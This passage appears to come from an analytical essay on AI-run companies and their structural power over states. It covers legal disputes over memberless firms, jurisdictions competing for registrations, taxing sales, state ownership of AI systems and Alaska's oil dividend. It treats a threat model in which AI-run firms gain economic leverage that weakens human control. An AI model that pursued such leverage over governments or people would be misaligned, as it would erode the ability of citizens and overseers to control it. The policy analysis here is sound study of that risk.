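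Matthew Scherer disputed this reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. Under the model statute that several American states follow, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. The dispute depends largely on whether a founder's agreement can override this rule, and courts may well decide that it cannot.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts Bayern's conclusion and adds that jurisdictions compete for company registrations, much as they compete on tax. Because companies can easily move their registration, one permissive country might be enough for AI-run companies to keep operating. Other countries could refuse to deal with them, but LoPucki points out that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register.

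Whether the law allows companies without members matters less for structural power than it may seem. An ordinary company with human shareholders could put an AI system in charge of its investments and satisfy all five premises, so a state could ban memberless companies and still depend on AI-run firms. A state that drew 40% of its revenue from AI-run firms would also hesitate to withdraw their legal status, for the same reason it would hesitate to tax them.

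### Taxing or owning the systems

A government can give a firm less reason to leave by taxing its sales in the country instead of the profits it reports there. Australia did this when it based its news charge on platforms' Australian advertising revenue. An AI-run firm could move its computers abroad and still owe the tax, unless it gave up its Australian customers. This works for a country with many customers, but a small country that hosts AI-run firms whose clients live elsewhere has few sales to tax. Such a country is also the most likely to draw 40% of its revenue from those firms.

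The state could instead own the AI systems. A state-owned firm would not leave to avoid a tax, although the government would have to finance its investment and bear its losses. Public ownership would reduce the structural power of business, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that it could worsen the problem they describe. If people lived on payments from a state that owned the main source of income, the state would gain economic leverage over them and they would lose their own.

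Alaska is a small example of both the danger and a remedy. The state has no personal income tax, has long relied heavily on oil revenue, and since 1982 has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents did not control the oil revenue, so they could not withhold it from him, but they could vote. The dividend became a leading issue in the 2018 election for governor, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore it in full.
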